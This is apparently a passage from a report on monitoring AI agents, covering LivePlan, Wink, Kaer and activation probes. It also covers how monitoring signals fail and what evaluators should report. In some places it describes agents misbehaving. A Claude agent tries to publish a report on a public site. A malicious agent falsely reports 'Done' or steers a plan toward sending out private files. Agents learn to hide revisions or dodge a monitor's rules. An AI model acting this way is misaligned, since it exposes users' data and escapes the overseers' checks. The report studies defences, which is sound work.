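LivePlan, the system in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, shows how a monitor can turn signs of trouble into advice. It runs alongside SWE-agent and checks each action after the agent proposes it but before the agent carries it out. Its rules use Graphectory's graph of actions and string of phases, with the agent's thoughts added to the graph:

| Signal | When the rule fires | Response |
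|---|---|---|
| Plan violation | The agent edits code before locating the fault, finishes without a patch, or submits a patch without validating it | Block the action and give advice |
| Oscillation | The agent keeps repeating the same thoughts or actions in a loop | Block the action and give advice |
| Stagnation | The agent spends more than seven steps in a row in one phase | Allow the action and give advice |
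| Repeated action | The agent returns to an earlier action | Allow the action and give advice |

None of these rules counts plan revisions. The rules for oscillation and repeated actions are closer to the loop rate, and the rule for plan violation compares the agent's actions with a fixed sequence of phases.

The researchers set the seven-step limit based on ordinary runs, in which the longest stretch in one phase averaged 5.64 steps when the agent solved the task and 7.61 when it didn't. Task difficulty probably explains part of this gap. LivePlan doesn't block long phases because they can be legitimate. For example, an agent may need to read a lot of code before fixing a bug that spans several files.

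LivePlan uses fixed rules to determine whether something is wrong, and a language model only to suggest what to do about it. The researchers separated these jobs because a model that has to give advice may invent a problem to advise on. Each rule comes with a standard message. If at least five steps have passed since the last tailored advice, a stronger advisor model reads the task, the recent steps and the standard message, and suggests one next step. LivePlan can block an agent up to five times in a row, then lets the action through.

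In one run, DeepSeek-V3 wrote an incomplete patch and then got stuck writing test scripts that failed to run. LivePlan detected the long validation phase at step 22, and the advisor told the agent to return to the main code. The agent submitted a correct patch at step 33. Without LivePlan, it had continued to step 55 and failed.

The researchers compared LivePlan with SAGE, an earlier method that replaces the whole plan. SAGE has the advisor read a finished run and write a new plan, and the agent then starts again. They also tested LivePlan's rules with only the standard messages, and an advisor that stepped in every five steps without any rules. The table shows the share of tasks solved on the Python part of SWE-bench Pro:

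| Method | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SWE-agent | 21.8% | 13.2% | 52.5% |
| SAGE | 18.8% | 18.2% | 50.4% |
| Rules with standard messages | 25.0% | 18.9% | 54.2% |
| Advisor every five steps | 28.8% | 26.1% | 54.5% |
| LivePlan | 34.1% | 28.4% | 58.0% |

SAGE made two of the three models worse, partly because its detailed plans contained errors that the weaker agents couldn't correct. One agent spent its first ten steps searching for a file that was in its plan but didn't exist, and it never wrote a patch, although it had solved the task with its original plan. A large revision based on bad information can therefore do more damage than the problem that prompted it.

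Part of LivePlan's improvement came simply from having a stronger model give advice. An advisor that stepped in every five steps, without any detection rules, achieved more than half of the gain for DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini. On tasks where the ordinary agent had got the same result twice, LivePlan's lead over this fixed-interval advisor was 3.2 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3, 2.1 for MiniMax, and 0.5 for Gemini (one task out of 213).

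At least one drift signal appeared in 86% of ordinary runs on SWE-bench Pro and 78% on SWE-bench Verified. The ordinary agents solved about half of the Verified tasks, so at least a quarter of the Verified runs must have succeeded despite a signal. This many alerts is tolerable in LivePlan because advice costs only $0.01 to $0.06 per task. A team that sent each alert to a person would have to review most of its runs.

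On SWE-bench Pro, 95.5% of DeepSeek-V3's runs showed oscillation, compared with 10.3% of MiniMax's. The gap was narrower on SWE-bench Verified, at 37.0% and 6.8%. A threshold that suits one model on one benchmark could therefore be badly wrong for another model or benchmark.

These experiments measured task success, not safety. LivePlan's rule against skipping validation resembles a safeguard, but an agent can satisfy it with a worthless test. Letting an action through after five blocks may be reasonable when the worst result is a bad patch, but not when the agent is about to delete a database.

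A monitor can also advise the agent without stopping it. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for coding agents at Meta. A separate model checks each run at fixed intervals for ignored instructions, loops and repeated tool errors. Before the researchers introduced it, about 29% of runs had at least one of these problems.

When Wink intervened once, the agent recovered in 91% of cases, according to an LLM judge that looked at the next 15 steps. Some agents might have recovered anyway, so a 15-day randomised comparison is better evidence. In that comparison, Wink significantly reduced tool errors, token use and how often engineers had to step in. The study didn't measure unsafe actions.

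Advice from a monitor can also trigger a revision. Wink's messages are invisible to the user, so an evaluator who sees only what the user sees could mistake a revision that follows one of these messages for an unprompted revision. The log should include every monitor message, and the evaluator should count the revisions that follow them separately.

### Rechecking the plan after every revision

A monitor can check the goal and safeguards after each revision instead of waiting for many. In an incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. This was a single revision with an obvious trigger, so counting revisions would have given no warning. An automatic check blocked the attempt because of where the report was going.

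Checking every revision needn't produce more false alerts than counting revisions. If each of the 10,000 runs in the earlier example contained three revisions, and the check wrongly rejected 0.4% of those revisions, there would be about 120 false alerts instead of 995.

Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Kaer*, apply this idea to systems in which a central planner assigns subtasks to several agents. One of the agents may be malicious and may use a failure report to influence the new plan. For example, it could claim that the task requires another agent to run a script, which then sends private files to the attacker. When a subtask fails, Kaer limits what the agent can change:

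1. The agent reports the failure by choosing from a fixed list of reasons, such as a missing file or an ambiguous instruction. The planner doesn't see anything the agent has written.
2. The planner proposes a repair using seven operations. It can run a subtask again, change its instruction, permissions or agent, add or remove a subtask, or change which earlier results a subtask receives. It can't alter finished subtasks.
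3. The software checks the whole revised plan. Each agent may use only the tools and models that the task allows, and may pass its results only to approved agents. The user has to authorise any exception to the task's permissions.
4. If the plan fails the check, the planner has to propose another repair. After a fixed number of rejected proposals or failed subtasks, the task ends.

Kaer therefore uses the number of failures as a limit rather than as evidence of danger. When the agent reaches the limit, it has to stop instead of continuing with a broken plan.

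Mallick and colleagues tested Kaer on 14 tasks that required replanning, with 14 kinds of attack. They ran 70 trials without an attacker and 820 with one for each system. The results with the model GPT-5.6 Sol were:

| System | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One, which has no defence against these attacks | 35.0% | 91.4% |
| ControlValve, which fixes its rules before the task starts | 69.8% | 54.3% |
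| Kaer with failure reports in the agent's own words | 75.7% | 74.3% |
| Kaer | 92.3% | 64.3% |

The two versions of Kaer differ only in the failure reports, so the fixed list of reasons accounts for the extra security. The list also prevented some useful revisions, because an agent could say that information was missing but not where to find it. However, it didn't consistently reduce the number of ordinary tasks completed. With GPT-5.6 Terra, Kaer completed slightly more tasks with the list than without it.

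Kaer replans only when it registers a failure, so a malicious agent could skip its work and report "Done" without triggering a revision. This attack succeeded in 34% of trials with GPT-5.6 Sol. Mallick and colleagues then added a model that checks each reported success and triggers replanning if the result is inadequate. When the attacker always reported success, this raised the share of blocked attacks from 87% to 97%. The extra opportunities to replan made the system safer, but a monitor that treated every revision as a warning would have rated it less safe.

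The plan check also has a gap, because none of its conditions requires a particular step to stay in the plan. The planner could remove a backup step, for example, and still pass. ARGUS would cover this case because it keeps such requirements outside the plan and checks them before each sensitive action.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* also notes that established methods for repairing plans need a formal plan, while LLM agents usually write theirs in ordinary language. Kaer avoids part of this problem by recording each subtask's agent, permissions and inputs in fixed fields. The instruction itself is still ordinary text, and the policy check doesn't examine it.

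### Predicting failure from a model's activations

A team with access to the model's internals can look for warning signs there instead of in the plan. *Goal-Drift Probes* trains linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The model worked as a step-by-step agent in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and the probes predicted three steps in advance whether a run would fail.

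The paper measures performance by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes reached 0.989, far above a baseline that used the agent's behaviour. On two separate sets of runs with different random seeds, they reached 0.88 to 0.91. The AUC was still at least 0.939 after the researchers removed information about the step number, so the probes didn't simply learn that later steps are riskier.

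A probe could warn of trouble even if the agent never writes down a plan. But despite the paper's title, these probes predict task failure, which differs from both goal drift and unsafe action. An agent that skips a scan and uploads a report may still complete its task. The team would need to train and test a probe on unsafe actions before using it as a safety monitor. Even a probe with a high AUC can produce mostly false alerts when unsafe runs are rare.

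### How the signal can fail

A revision count becomes useless if agents stop writing down their plans. When Paglieri and colleagues penalized planning tokens, agents wrote fewer and shorter plans but scored almost the same, so an agent can lose much of its visible planning without appearing less capable. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model is harder to monitor.

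Training can also weaken the signal more directly. If developers penalise an agent for each visible revision, it may learn to change course without saying so. LivePlan proposes training agents to follow a monitor's advice, with rewards for the process as well as the result. This could make the advice more effective, but an agent might learn to avoid the patterns that trigger the monitor's rules without fixing the underlying problems. Developers who want to use the count as a warning should leave it out of the reward.

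A team can test for this loss by comparing written revisions with changes of direction in the agent's actions. Suppose an old model averages three written revisions and three changes of direction per run, and a new one averages one written revision but still changes direction three times. The new model probably isn't more stable, and the monitor now misses most of its revisions.

Monitors that judge actions don't depend on written plans. Anthropic's classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, partly so that the agent's arguments can't lead it to approve a dangerous action. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching overeager actions. But without them, the classifier can't always determine where a detail came from. If an agent cancels a job the user never named, for instance, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up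 the job's number or made it up.

A threshold can also cause harm by discouraging revisions the agent needs. Suppose a monitor blocks plan changes after the third, and the agent meets five permanent failures. The agent can revise its plan for the first three, but then has to keep a plan that no longer works. If the team needs a limit, reaching it should lead to a safe stop or a request for help. Anthropic's system, for example, stops the agent and consults the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is available, it ends the run.

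### What to report

A report of revision rates should state:

- what counted as a revision, and the detector's precision and recall for each model;
- the denominator, the number of runs, and how the evaluator averaged across them;
- the model version and scaffold, including the prompt, the rule for replanning and the treatment of summaries;
- the tasks and competent runs behind the baseline, with the number and type of failures in them;
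- the number of unprompted revisions, dropped safeguards and unanswered triggers;
- how the evaluator identified unsafe actions, and how many runs contained one;
- the alert threshold, whether the evaluator chose it before seeing the results, and the true and false alerts expected in actual use;
- what each alert did, and how many revisions followed the monitor's own advice;
- whether developers used revision counts or monitor alerts in training.
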